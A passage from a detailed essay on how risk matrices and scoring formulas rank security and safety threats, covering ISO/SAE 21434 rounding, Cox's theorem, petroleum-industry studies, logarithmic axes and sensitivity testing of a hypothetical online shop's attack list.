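- **Major impact, medium feasibility.** The formula gives 3.25, which becomes the matrix's 3 unless the analyst always rounds up.
- **Major impact, low feasibility, and moderate impact, medium feasibility.** The formula gives 2.5 for both. Rounding down or rounding halves to even gives the matrix's 2, while rounding halves up gives 3.
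- **Severe impact, very low feasibility.** The formula gives 1 and the matrix has 2, so no rounding rule can make them agree.

Rounding halves up therefore gives results that differ from the matrix in three cells, while rounding halves to even gives a different result in one.

It is unclear whether the analyst has to round. Breier and Hou describe the risk value as an integer, but in the Taiwanese guideline's wording, the requirement is only for a numerical value from 1 to 5 inclusive. Under that wording, a company could report 2.5 and comply. It would then have to decide whether it may retain a risk of 2.5, because the guideline's treatment rules cover only whole numbers.

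The matrix and the formula disagree on severe attacks with very low feasibility because the formula multiplies impact by a feasibility value of zero, which cancels the impact rating. If the ten successful hardware attacks that Breier and Hou examined had severe impact and an analyst rated their feasibility by distance, they would all score 2 in the matrix but 1 with the formula. The matrix is more sensible here, although it places these attacks only one level above the minimum.

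A company that wants a formula can make it reproduce all 16 cells of the matrix by counting very low feasibility as 0.5 instead of 0 and always rounding down. For example, at very low feasibility, severe impact gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and major impact gives 1.75, which rounds down to 1. All these numbers are multiples of a quarter, which computers store exactly, so the result does not depend on the software.

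Merola and colleagues avoid the jump between levels by using fuzzy logic, which lets an attack belong partly to one category and partly to the next. The method gives the risk on a continuous scale, together with a measure of its spread. Its results agreed with those of the traditional method on a case study from the standard. A company still needs a cut-off to decide which threats to treat, but it can see on this scale when a threat lies close to the cut-off.

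These examples come from the first edition of the standard, ISO/SAE (2021), which ud din and Ahmed still cited in November 2026. A new edition could change the annex examples without changing the requirement to give a value from 1 to 5. A company can keep old and new results comparable by recording the edition, the matrix or formula, and the rounding rule with each assessment.

### Sending level 3 and above to penetration testing

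The standard does not specify what a company should do at each risk level. Costantino and colleagues list this lack of intervention thresholds among its main limitations, because two companies that find the same risk in the same kind of component can treat it differently. They suggest guidelines for thresholds in each part of the vehicle, such as the chassis or the powertrain.

Some companies choose their own threshold for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to carry out an attack. Yang and colleagues describe one for DefenseWeaver, their tool for finding attack routes and rating risks with language models. They write that threats with a level "greater than" 3 need testing, but their examples are the three combinations at exactly level 3 in the matrix. They probably mean level 3 and above.

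They also report how 101 threat scenarios for one vehicle network spread over the matrix. Of these, 17 had moderate impact and medium feasibility, and 6 had major impact and low feasibility. All 23 get 2.5 from the formula, so the rounding rule decides whether anyone tests them:

| Risk level | Matrix | Formula, halves to even | Formula, halves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 31 | 24 | 1 |
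| 3 | 17 | 17 | 40 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sent to testing | 37 | 37 | 60 |

Rounding halves up increases the number of tests by 62% and leaves level 2 almost empty. A company that calculates the levels in a spreadsheet would send 60 scenarios to testing, while one that uses Python's default rounding would send 37.

The wording of the threshold matters about as much. If "greater than 3" meant level 4 and above, the matrix would send 20 scenarios to testing. The unrounded formula would send 26, because the six scenarios with major impact and medium feasibility score 3.25.

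Testing all 60 is more cautious but not necessarily better. A scenario with moderate impact and medium feasibility may deserve less of the testers' time than one of the seven with severe impact and very low feasibility, which stay below the threshold under every rule. Penetration testing is one of the few ways to find out whether a feasibility rating was right. Yang and colleagues report that such tests confirmed 11 attack routes in four vehicle projects. A company that tests only from level 3 upward never learns how many of its level 2 ratings were too low, so testing a small random sample of the lower levels seems worthwhile.

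### When an attack no longer needs design data

The study by ud din and Ahmed at Ohio State University shows how much a new attack method can change a risk value. They simulated attacks on a lane-keeping system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Two of the attacks push the car out of its lane while triggering almost no alarms from the monitors on its internal network. One requires confidential design data, while the other requires only recordings of normal network traffic.

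| Factor | With design data | Without design data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | low | high |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 3 | 5 |

In the simulation, both attacks held the car outside its lane for about 9.2 of their 9.6 seconds, so both have a severe impact. An assessment that considered only the attack that uses design data would have given the threat a 3, but the need for that data stopped affecting the rating once an attack without it was known.

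Ud din and Ahmed attribute the whole drop of 13 points to the lost need for design data, but the knowledge factor accounts for only 7 of them. Removing only those 7 points would leave a total of 14, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. The attack reaches 5 because they also judge that it takes a week instead of a month and a proficient attacker instead of an expert. These judgements are plausible, since the method relies on standard statistics. The rise to 5 doesn't depend on the expertise score, because an assessor who rated the work as an expert's job and left the other scores alone would still get 11 points and high feasibility.

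### Five attacks with a risk value of 5

Four conventional attacks on the same system also get a risk value of 5. They withhold a signal, replace it with random values, replay an old recording, or freeze it at its last value. The monitors detect these attacks far more often than the hidden ones. To show the difference, ud din and Ahmed add a factor to the standard's formula:

R = 1 + I × F × E,

where E is the share of the attacked signal samples that the best monitor does not flag. If the best monitor flags every sample, E is 0 and the risk value falls to 1.

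| Attack | Highest alarm rate | Risk value | Value with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, without design data | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Hidden, with design data | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Frozen signal | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replayed recording | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Withheld signal | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

The new factor spreads the scores of the five attacks from 1.00 to 4.91 and moves the hidden attack that needs design data from last place to second. This ranking is useful to a manufacturer that wants to know what its monitors still miss.

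The tie at 5 depended partly on the cut-offs, however. The study rates a departure from the lane as major if it lasts less than a second and severe if it lasts longer. Withholding the signal kept the car outside its lane for 1.02 seconds. A departure 0.03 seconds shorter would have been rated major, which would have lowered the risk value to 4.

### Whether detectability belongs in the score

The argument for including detection is that a company has a limited budget, and an attack that the car can recognise and stop is less urgent than one that nobody notices. Engineers already rate detection in failure analysis. Railway security has a related rule. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs*, the German pre-standard DIN VDE V 0831-104 lowers the feasibility by one point if the attacker has to be on site, because of the risk of discovery.

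But an alarm does not stop an attack by itself. In the simulation, the random values set off alarms on 99.9% of the samples, and the car still spent 9 seconds outside its lane and strayed up to 25 metres from its path. Under the Taiwanese guideline's rules, the company could retain this risk, with its value of 1.01. That value makes sense only if the car responds to the alarm in time, for example by handing control back to the driver, and the factor E does not measure whether it does.

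The share of flagged samples is also a poor measure of whether anyone would notice the attack, which lasts 9.6 seconds at a thousand samples per second. When the signal freezes, the best monitor flags more than 6,000 samples, against about 96 false alarms in normal driving. That should be enough for a driver or an automatic response, yet the frozen signal gets more than twice the risk value of the random-value attack. A better factor would compare the time until a dependable alarm with the time until the car leaves its lane.

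Another difficulty is that the adjusted value depends on a protection that the assessment is supposed to justify. A manufacturer might give an attack a value of 1 because its monitor catches the attack. If the manufacturer later wants to save money, that low value makes the monitor seem unnecessary. Calculating the risk both with and without the monitor prevents this mistake, and the difference between the two values is the monitor's contribution.

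The standard's existing factors may also cover part of detectability. ud din and Ahmed argue that none of the five factors can express it, but the Taiwanese guideline includes the need to stay undiscovered and evade detection in the window of opportunity. Even so, the window of opportunity has little effect on easy attacks. The random values score 1 point in total, and raising the window to its maximum of 10 would bring the total only to 10, which is still high feasibility. The replayed recording would go from 8 points to 14, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. An analyst who rates the window this way and then multiplies by E counts detection twice.

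Finally, the factor causes a problem when the threshold is level 3. An attack with severe impact and low feasibility scores exactly 3, so any alarm pushes it below the threshold unless the analyst rounds the score. The hidden attack that needs design data drops to 2.96 and would not be penetration tested, although the best monitor flags only 2.2% of its samples, barely more than the 1% it flags in normal driving.

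Detectability is therefore more useful recorded next to the risk value than included in its calculation. The manufacturer can still sort the attacks at level 5 by how well its monitors detect them, and can lower a risk value once a test shows that the car responds to the alarm in time.

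## Whether the levels match the size of the risks

A company that treats its level 5 attacks before its level 3 attacks assumes that the level 5 attacks are larger risks. This assumption is easier to check in safety engineering than in security, and examples from that field show how poorly a level can match the size of a risk.

### A fuel leak in the wrong order

Krisper takes one such example from Cox, in which an analyst rates two fuel leaks with the matrix in the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week.

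| | Small leak | Large leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per spill | 1 ounce | 10 pounds (160 ounces) |
| Spills per week | 840 | 1 |
| Fuel lost per week | 52.5 pounds | 10 pounds |
| Frequency rating | frequent | frequent |
| Severity rating | negligible | marginal or critical |
| Risk level | medium | high |

The small leak loses more than five times as much fuel as the large one but gets the lower level. The large leak's spills are 160 times as big, which moves it up one or two severity categories. The small leak spills 840 times as often, but this has no effect because the scale has no category above "frequent". A stricter analyst might rate the large leak's weekly spills as only "probable". If their severity were rated marginal, both leaks would then get medium, which is still wrong.

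The same thing can happen with the shop assistant. If 10,000 people each talk the assistant into a €40 refund, the shop loses €400,000, yet a single theft of €100,000 would get the higher impact rating. The analyst could rate a year's worth of attacks instead of one, but would then have to estimate how many there will be.

### Three conditions on the colours

Cox worked out when the colours of a matrix can agree with the size of the risks. His analysis assumes that both axes are measurable, so every hazard has a true probability and a true loss, each scaled from 0 to 1. The size of a risk is its probability times its loss. In the simplest case, the matrix divides each axis into equal steps. Green cells mark the lowest risk level, red cells the highest, and yellow cells everything between.

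A blog post on the proof, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, sets out three conditions. Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness means that when probability and loss rise together, a risk cannot pass from green to red without going through yellow. Consistent colouring means that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can colour risks consistently everywhere, because lines of equal risk are sloping curves and cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore requires consistent colouring only at the extremes. A cell must be red if some of its risks equal risks in red cells and none equal risks in green cells, and the reverse holds for green. Both rules exempt cells that have to separate the two colours.

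These conditions leave almost no freedom in coloring the cells. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix in which each category covers a quarter of its axis might have a red cell directly above a green one. Both cells cover losses from 0.75 to 1, but the red cell covers probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75 and the green cell covers probabilities from 0.25 to 0.5. A risk with probability 0.49 and loss 0.99 is then green and has a size of 0.485, while a risk with probability 0.51 and loss 0.76 is red and has a size of 0.388. The smaller risk gets the higher rating, so weak consistency fails. The same happens wherever red and green cells share an edge, because the line of equal risk through the middle of that edge slopes down and so enters both cells.

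The bottom row and the left column cannot contain red cells either, since they reach down to a probability or a loss of zero. For example, a risk with a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.01 falls in the bottom right corner and has a size of 0.01, which is smaller than the 0.04 of a risk with 0.2 on both axes, in the green bottom left cell. Betweenness and consistent colouring then make the whole bottom row and left column green, so no cell in the second row or column can be red, because it would touch a green one.

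For a 3 by 3 matrix with three colours, this leaves a single pattern of five green cells, three yellow and one red. A 4 by 4 matrix also has only one pattern, with seven green cells, five yellow and a block of four red in the top right corner. No 2 by 2 matrix passes, because it has no room for yellow between green and red.

In a 5 by 5 matrix with equal steps, at most eight cells can be red. Removing the first two rows and columns leaves nine, but the centre cell cannot be red because it contains risks as small as 0.16, while green cells contain risks of up to 0.20. The other eight are exactly the cells whose labels multiply to 12 or more, the cut-off for high risk in *STRIDE-AI*. Using the mean of the two ratings also makes the cell for attack D, the administrator takeover, high. That cell could not be red if the shop's ratings were equal steps of loss and probability.

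The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 matches the permitted 4 by 4 pattern in 14 of its 16 cells if level 1 counts as green, levels 2 and 3 as yellow, and levels 4 and 5 as red. Of the other two cells, severe impact with very low feasibility is level 2 but would have to be green, and major impact with medium feasibility is level 3 but would have to be red.

Many analysts will dislike the rule that the rarest catastrophes must be green. They could object that expected loss is the wrong measure of size. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a risk depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible losses, and that colours set without that information are meaningless. In his example, two managers have the same forecast of earthquake costs. The one who counts costs above 20 units as a loss faces a significant risk, but the one who counts only costs above 28 does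 not. A shop that could survive a hundred losses of €100,000 but not one of €10 million has good reason to treat the two differently.

But this objection does not remove the pattern, because the loss axis can measure how bad each outcome is for the shop instead of its cost in euros, and the same argument then applies. The bottom row has to be green because its probabilities reach zero. A lowest category with a floor, such as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred a year", would not require any particular colour for a catastrophic loss.

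### Risks that the levels cannot order

Even a matrix that meets all three conditions settles the order of only a small share of risk pairs. From the colours alone, an analyst can be certain which of two risks is larger only if one is red and the other green. If probabilities and losses are independent and evenly spread, this is true of about 12% of random pairs in the permitted 3 by 3 matrix (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) and about 22% in the 4 by 4 matrix. For typical matrices, Cox puts the share below 10%.

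Part of the reason is range compression, which means giving one level to risks of very different sizes. This happens with the shop's attacks if each category stands for ten times the loss or probability of the one below. When the analyst divides the product by 5 and rounds up, attack G, the free script, and attack B, the hidden instructions in an email, both get level 4, although the expected loss is €1 million a year for G and €100,000 for B. Attack C, the undeserved refunds, gets level 3 although its expected loss is the same as B's.

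Some comparisons are also uncertain even though they hold whatever numbers the analyst gives the categories. G outranks B under any such numbering, but on axes with equal steps, G could have a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.62, and B could have 0.78 for both. B would then be the larger risk, at 0.61 against 0.51.

The order can even be worse than random when high probabilities go with low losses and the reverse. Suppose that a 2 by 2 matrix has its cut-offs at 0.5, and that the probability and loss of every risk on the list add up to 0.75:

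| Loss | Probability | Size of the risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |

In this case, every medium risk is smaller than every low one. An analyst who relied on the levels would get every comparison between the two groups wrong, while guessing at random would get about half right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such cases. Weak consistency prevents these reversals between red and green risks, but not those involving yellow. In the permitted 4 by 4 matrix, a risk with probability 0.24 and loss 0.96 is green, and one with 0.3 for both is yellow, though the first is more than twice as large.

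Lists of attacks probably tend to show this pattern, because if an attack is very harmful and easy, someone has usually carried it out already and the owner has fixed the flaw. That leaves easy attacks that do limited harm and harmful attacks that take great effort, like A and D on the shop's list.

### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) looked for these faults in practice. They searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. After dropping the 120 published before 2000, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing papers that repeated an example left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's requirements. In eight of them, a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than one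 in a red cell.

The papers also defined categories differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in two of them and more than once in ten years in another. The top category for losses often had no upper limit, so in the drilling matrix that Thomas and colleagues use as their main example, a loss of just over $20 million and one of $50 billion get the same score.

That example has three possible outcomes of losing drilling fluid in a well. Some companies number their categories so that 6 is the worst, and others so that 1 is the worst. In five of the thirty papers, 1 was the worst.

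| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Upward score (rank) | Downward score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1) |

Numbering the scales downward instead of upward moves the blowout from last place to first, although nobody has changed a category. When pairs of ratings have the same sum, multiplying upward scores puts the most balanced pair first, and multiplying downward scores puts the most lopsided pair first. The ratings for well control and for the blowout both add up to 8 on the upward scale, so the direction of the numbering decides their order. The expected losses are $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, and the upward scale puts the largest, the blowout, last. These figures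 use the midpoint of each loss range and assume an upper limit of $80 million for a blowout. If the shop numbered its scales downward, attack A, the corrupted model, would rise from last place to fifth.

Thomas and colleagues also moved the cut-offs. They kept the lowest probability category at 1% or less and made each further cut-off n times the one before. Small changes in n are enough to reorder the three outcomes on the upward scale:

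| n | Probability cut-offs | Fluid losses | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1%, 2.2%, 4.6%, 9.9%, 21.4% | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 1%, 2.2%, 4.8%, 10.6%, 23.4% | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 1%, 2.3%, 5.1%, 11.4%, 25.6% | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

Well control moves from first to last and then to second in the ranking as n rises by a tenth. Its probability of 10% is close to one cut-off, and the blowout's 5% is close to another. Varying the cut-offs for losses on the upward scale instead did not change the order.

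Their last measure is the lie factor, a term used for charts that exaggerate or shrink the data. It divides the relative change in the real quantity by the relative change in the score, so a value of 1 would mean that scores were proportional to losses. Between the third and fourth loss categories, the midpoint rises from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises by 33%, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. Thomas and colleagues calculate average lie factors for nine of the papers. The averages range from 1 to 745 for loss and, in the five papers that allow the calculation, from 3 to 5,935 for probability.

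The lie factor is a fair criticism of multiplied scores, but it does not show that the categories are bad. If each category stands for ten times the loss of the one below, the step from 4 to 5 has a lie factor of 36. This is harmless if the analyst adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. Thomas and colleagues also criticize one paper's loss categories as distorted because they cover 0.1%, 0.9%, 9% and 90% of the range. However, the upper limits of those categories rise in tenfold steps, which others recommend as a way to fix distortion.

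The thirty papers are not a sample of all matrix users, because the study included only papers that promoted the method. The study did not observe any company's decisions, so it can't show how much money the faults cost or how much they reduced safety. Thomas and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who recommend matrices, and found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

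### The case for keeping matrices

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper goes further, advising people to avoid them altogether and use estimated ranges and simulation instead.

Defenders mostly point to how a matrix helps the people who use it. Julian Talbot (2018), who carries out security risk assessments, says matrices encourage robust discussion, bring some consistency to setting priorities, and produce timely results in a workshop. He adds that the discussion can be worth more than the rating itself. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly argues in *Safety Risk Matrices* that a matrix gives senior managers a quick view of the most significant issues without swamping them with detail. Even Thomas and colleagues grant that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that makes people discuss the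 risks will help.

A team could, however, rate impact and feasibility, argue about the difficult cases, and write down its reasons without combining the ratings into a score. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, accepts that a matrix gives structure and makes an assessment more transparent and probably more consistent. It also cites research by Ball and Watt in which people using the same kind of tool gave vastly different ratings, and concludes that every output level needs an unambiguous definition, preferably in numbers.

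Readers may interpret a word differently even when it has been defined in numbers. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Budescu and colleagues in which guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9. Participants who read the phrase still gave it probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99. When a team has a number, it should therefore record it alongside the label.

Talbot (2023) replies to the critics in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, arguing that the petroleum example rates vague events, such as a blowout, without saying what causes them or what they damage, and that any tool would fail with such inputs. This is good advice for writing risk statements, but it does not explain the reversal. Each outcome has the same probability and loss under both numberings, so describing the events more precisely would not stop the products from changing order.

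Two of Talbot's other replies are stronger. Under the general risk management standard ISO 31000, a company decides on treatment in a separate evaluation step, so the level need not determine where the money goes. Talbot also offers a reason why ratings crowd in the middle of the scale, which Thomas and colleagues see as a bias. In six papers with more than 15 outcomes each, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the loss scores avoided the ends of the scale. Talbot argues that companies have already dealt with the risks that are both likely and catastrophic, and don't bother to list the trivial ones. Both causes probably contribute, but we can't tell from the percentages how much each does. If scores were spread evenly over a five-point scale, 60% would fall between 2 and 4, so the 52% for losses is no evidence of bias.

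Talbot says that every method has difficulty when probability and loss are negatively correlated, as with rare catastrophes and frequent small losses. Such risks are difficult to estimate, but someone who has the probabilities and losses can multiply them and get the order right, whereas a matrix can still get it wrong. Talbot also notes that many successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak evidence that matrices work, since unsuccessful organisations presumably use them too.

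The criticism has had little effect on practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little practical use of Cox's warning in the public health literature six years after he published it. In 2026, *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* still listed matrices among the most widely used risk assessment tools and described multiplication as the traditional way to score them.

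### Logarithmic axes and calibrated levels

Risk matrices are likely to stay in use, so they are worth designing well. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, where each category's range is a fixed multiple of the one below, because they separate hazards better when the hazards vary widely in size.

The shop's attacks show how much this can matter. Suppose that losses run up to €10 million and yearly probabilities up to 100%, and that the analyst divides each axis into five equal steps of €2 million and 20 percentage points. The attacks keep the losses and probabilities of the tenfold scales:

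| Attack | Loss | Probability | Expected loss per year | Cell with equal steps | Cell with tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (script) | €1 million | 100% | €1 million | 1, 5 | 4, 5 |
| B (email) | €1 million | 10% | €100,000 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| C (refunds) | €100,000 | 100% | €100,000 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| D (administrator) | €10 million | 0.1% | €10,000 | 5, 1 | 5, 2 |
| A (corrupted model) | €10 million | 0.01% | €1,000 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
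| F (help pages) | €100,000 | 1% | €1,000 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| E (flooding) | €10,000 | 10% | €1,000 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

With equal steps, all seven attacks fall in the lowest category on at least one axis, so under Cox's conditions all of them would be green. The email attack has a hundred times the expected loss of the flooding attack, yet the two share a cell. With tenfold steps, every attack has its own cell.

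Logarithmic axes also straighten the lines of equal risk. If the steps on both axes multiply by the same factor, equal risks lie along the diagonals of the matrix, where the ratings have the same sum. With tenfold categories, the risks in a cell still span a factor of 100, so the ranges of two cells overlap unless the sums of their ratings differ by at least 2. A reader can therefore tell which of two cells holds the larger risks in 190 of the 300 pairs of cells, compared with 168 when the steps are equal and start at zero. This gain is modest, and most of the benefit of logarithmic axes comes from spreading real risks over more cells.

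To calibrate a matrix, the analyst works out which risks each cell covers and draws the boundaries between levels at chosen values. Primatech, a process safety company, notes that no industry or government standard exists for these matrices, so companies construct them intuitively but arbitrarily. Its slides list the lack of calibration among the main problems. On the shop's tenfold scales, treating every attack with a sum of 8 or more as high sets the threshold at €100,000 a year. This rule rates G, B and C as high, as does the square root of the product. The mean of the ratings also counts a sum of 7 as high, which lowers the threshold to €10,000. Managers can discuss an amount of money more easily than a choice between two formulas.

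Open-ended categories at the top and bottom of the scale lose this benefit. A lowest category of "less than 0.01%" again reaches down to zero, and a highest category of "more than €10 million" again groups very different losses together.

Drawing the cells at their true size may help readers too. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix whose cells grow with the risk, a design the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. If each question offered two options, guessing would give about nine correct answers.

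### Weather warnings and fuzzy scores

Weather services also use risk matrices, and they soon find out whether a forecast event happened. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a design in which a warning level can never fall when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe.

In the example for heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster estimates the probabilities of more than 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain in 24 hours. Cut-offs at 10%, 40% and 70% place each estimate in a cell of the matrix, and the warning is the highest level among the three cells. The categories are nested, so the probability of moderate rain or worse includes the probabilities of severe and extreme rain.

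Taggart and Wilke show that assessing each rain category separately can produce a lower warning for the more threatening forecast. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and it leads to no warning because every figure is below 10%. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and it leads to a yellow warning. The first forecast is more threatening, with a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse.

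Security analysts can also underestimate a threat by splitting it into narrow scenarios. A team might rate the theft of ten customer records, a thousand records and the whole database as three separate scenarios, each with low feasibility, and none might reach the threshold. If the team instead rates the feasibility of stealing at least ten records, that rating includes the larger thefts.

Taggart and Wilke's design also keeps the bottom row and the left column at the lowest level. The UK Met Office's matrix has some yellow cells in the bottom row. Read literally, these would mean a permanent yellow warning, because the likelihood of severe weather is always at least in the lowest category. In practice, the Met Office requires some small positive likelihood before it issues a warning. Taggart and Wilke add a scoring method that gives forecasters their best expected score if they follow the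 rules, so a service can measure whether its warnings improve. The method requires a record of what happened after each forecast, which security teams seldom have.

Merola and colleagues use fuzzy logic to address a different loss of information, the jump at a cut-off. In their illustration, a temperature of 25 degrees counts as 75% average and 25% high. Rules in plain language then connect the inputs to an output. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the lower of their two percentages determines how strongly the rule applies. When it joins them with "or", the higher percentage does.

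In the debug-port attack on a car's control unit, a second day of work raised the points from 13 to 14 and lowered feasibility from high to medium, so with severe impact the risk value would fall from 5 to 4. An analyst could instead treat 13 points as 55% high and 45% medium, and 14 points as 45% high and 55% medium. One rule assigns a risk value of 5 to severe impact with high feasibility, and another assigns 4 to severe impact with medium feasibility. Weighting the two values by these percentages gives 4.55 for 13 points and 4.45 for 14, so the extra day of work makes an appropriately small difference of 0.1.

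The analyst still has to choose the membership degrees, from expert knowledge or past data, and the rules express the same judgements as the cells of a matrix. If a matrix ranks a rare catastrophe too low, a fuzzy version of it will too, though with a smoother transition between levels.

### Which results hold for feasibility

Cox's measure of size needs a probability, which a feasibility rating does not provide. Without one, nobody can calculate what share of attack pairs a feasibility matrix orders correctly, so his figure of less than 10% does not apply. His rule that the bottom row must be green doesn't apply either, because it requires the risk to fall to zero at the lower edge, and an attack with very low feasibility may still be quite likely if a wealthy state wants it badly enough. His theorem therefore doesn't show that the standard's level 2 for severe impact and very low feasibility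 is an error.

The ban on red cells next to green ones holds more widely. It assumes only that risk rises continuously with both ease and harm, not that the two multiply, so a slightly harder attack with slightly more harm can be an equal risk. An analyst can therefore apply the ban and betweenness to any feasibility matrix, since both concern only the arrangement of the levels. The car industry's action priority table breaks the ban where it jumps straight from low to high.

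Range compression can be identified without estimating probabilities. Losses in euros can differ a thousandfold within one impact category, and the standard's high feasibility band covers everything from 0 to 13 points of effort. A company can remedy this for impact by defining its categories in tenfold steps of money. For feasibility, the size of the steps remains a guess.

The warning about negative correlation applies in a weaker form. More harmful attacks are often harder to carry out, and the levels are least reliable for comparing two attacks when one is more harmful and the other is easier. Without probabilities, though, nobody can say whether a given matrix does worse than chance.

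Feasibility ratings leave out motive, so even a perfectly designed matrix gives the same level to two equally easy and equally harmful attacks when thieves want to carry out only one of them. Cox's analysis does not cover this additional error.

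## Testing how far a ranking depends on the scoring choices

Under the rule "product divided by 5, rounded up", the online shop treats attacks B (hidden instructions in an email) and G (the free script) first. This result depends on fourteen ratings, a formula, a rounding rule and a threshold, and a competent analyst could have chosen any of these differently. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by how prepared they are for possible artificial sentience, cites Saltelli's warning that an index without sensitivity analysis can be "constructed to tell any story", and this warning also applies to a list of attacks.

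An analyst can test the ranking in a spreadsheet by changing one rating at a time, swapping the scoring rules, treating all the ratings as uncertain at once, and measuring how well the resulting rankings agree.

### Moving one rating at a time

The sheet has a row for each attack, with impact in column B, feasibility in column C and the level in column D, calculated as `=ROUNDUP(B2*C2/5,0)`. An attack is high-risk at level 4 or 5, which means impact times feasibility is at least 16. The analyst raises and lowers each rating by one step, one rating at a time, and records which attacks enter or leave the high-risk set.

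Seven attacks with two ratings each allow 28 such changes, but five of them would go off the end of the scale. Of the remaining 23, four change the high-risk set:

| Change | Product | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G, impact 4 to 3 | 20 to 15 | G leaves |
| B, impact 4 to 3 | 16 to 12 | B leaves |
| B, feasibility 4 to 3 | 16 to 12 | B leaves |
| C, impact 3 to 4 | 15 to 20 | C enters |

Three of the four changes are to impact ratings. If their feasibility drops by a step, G stays in the set and C (the undeserved refunds) stays out, so a team with one hour left for checking should spend it on how much harm B, C and G would do. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a safety study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, recommends using simulation to find out which expert inputs influence a ranking most.

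An analyst who is too strict or too generous usually errs in the same direction on every attack, so it also helps to shift all the ratings in a column together. Lowering all seven impact ratings by one leaves no high-risk attacks, and raising them by one adds C to the high-risk set of B and G. Lowering every feasibility rating by one leaves only G in the set, and raising them all by one does not change it.

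### Swapping the formula, the rounding rule and the cut-offs

The analyst next keeps the ratings the same and changes the scoring rules. G is the only attack that all five of the shop's formulas rate high. Rounding the divided product down instead of up leaves G as the only attack in the priority set. Starting priority treatment at level 3 adds C to the priority set, and starting it at level 5 leaves the set with no attacks.

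The alternatives should include only rules that someone would defend, because extreme ones can make a ranking look fragile. Baweja (2026), in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, scored seven simulated designs for receivers of satellite positioning and timing signals, using a weighted average of seven sub-scores. Baweja drew 2,000 sets of weights for each of five threat scenarios. The winning design changed in 5.3% of draws when the weights could take any values, and in 0.4% when they were nearly equal. The wider range includes sets that put almost all the weight on one sub-score, which Baweja thinks no analyst would choose.

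The average of 5.3% also combines scenarios with different results. Under jamming and similar attacks, one design was clearly better than the rest, and new weights changed the winner in only about 1% of draws. Without an attack, two designs were close, and the winner changed in 22% of draws. Baweja remarks that a single number is reliable mainly in cases like the first, where the buyer hardly needs it.

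The shop can also test weights by replacing the product with w × impact + (1 − w) × feasibility. G comes first as long as impact has less than 75% of the weight, and D (the takeover of an administrator's account) comes first above that. At 50%, B ties with C, and A (the corrupted model), E (the flooding) and F (the false help pages) tie with one another. The order is G, B, C, D, A, F, E with slightly more weight on impact, and G, C, B, D, E, F, A with slightly less.

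*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) describes an established measure of robustness, the share of all possible weights that produce a given ranking. By that measure, the order G, B, C, D, A, F, E scores 10%, because it holds only when impact has between 50% and 60% of the weight. The paper proposes also counting weights that produce a similar ranking, with similarity judged by which changes matter to the user. The shop cares about the top of the list, not whether F comes before E, and G is among the first two attacks over 80% of the range of weights.

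### Treating all the ratings as uncertain

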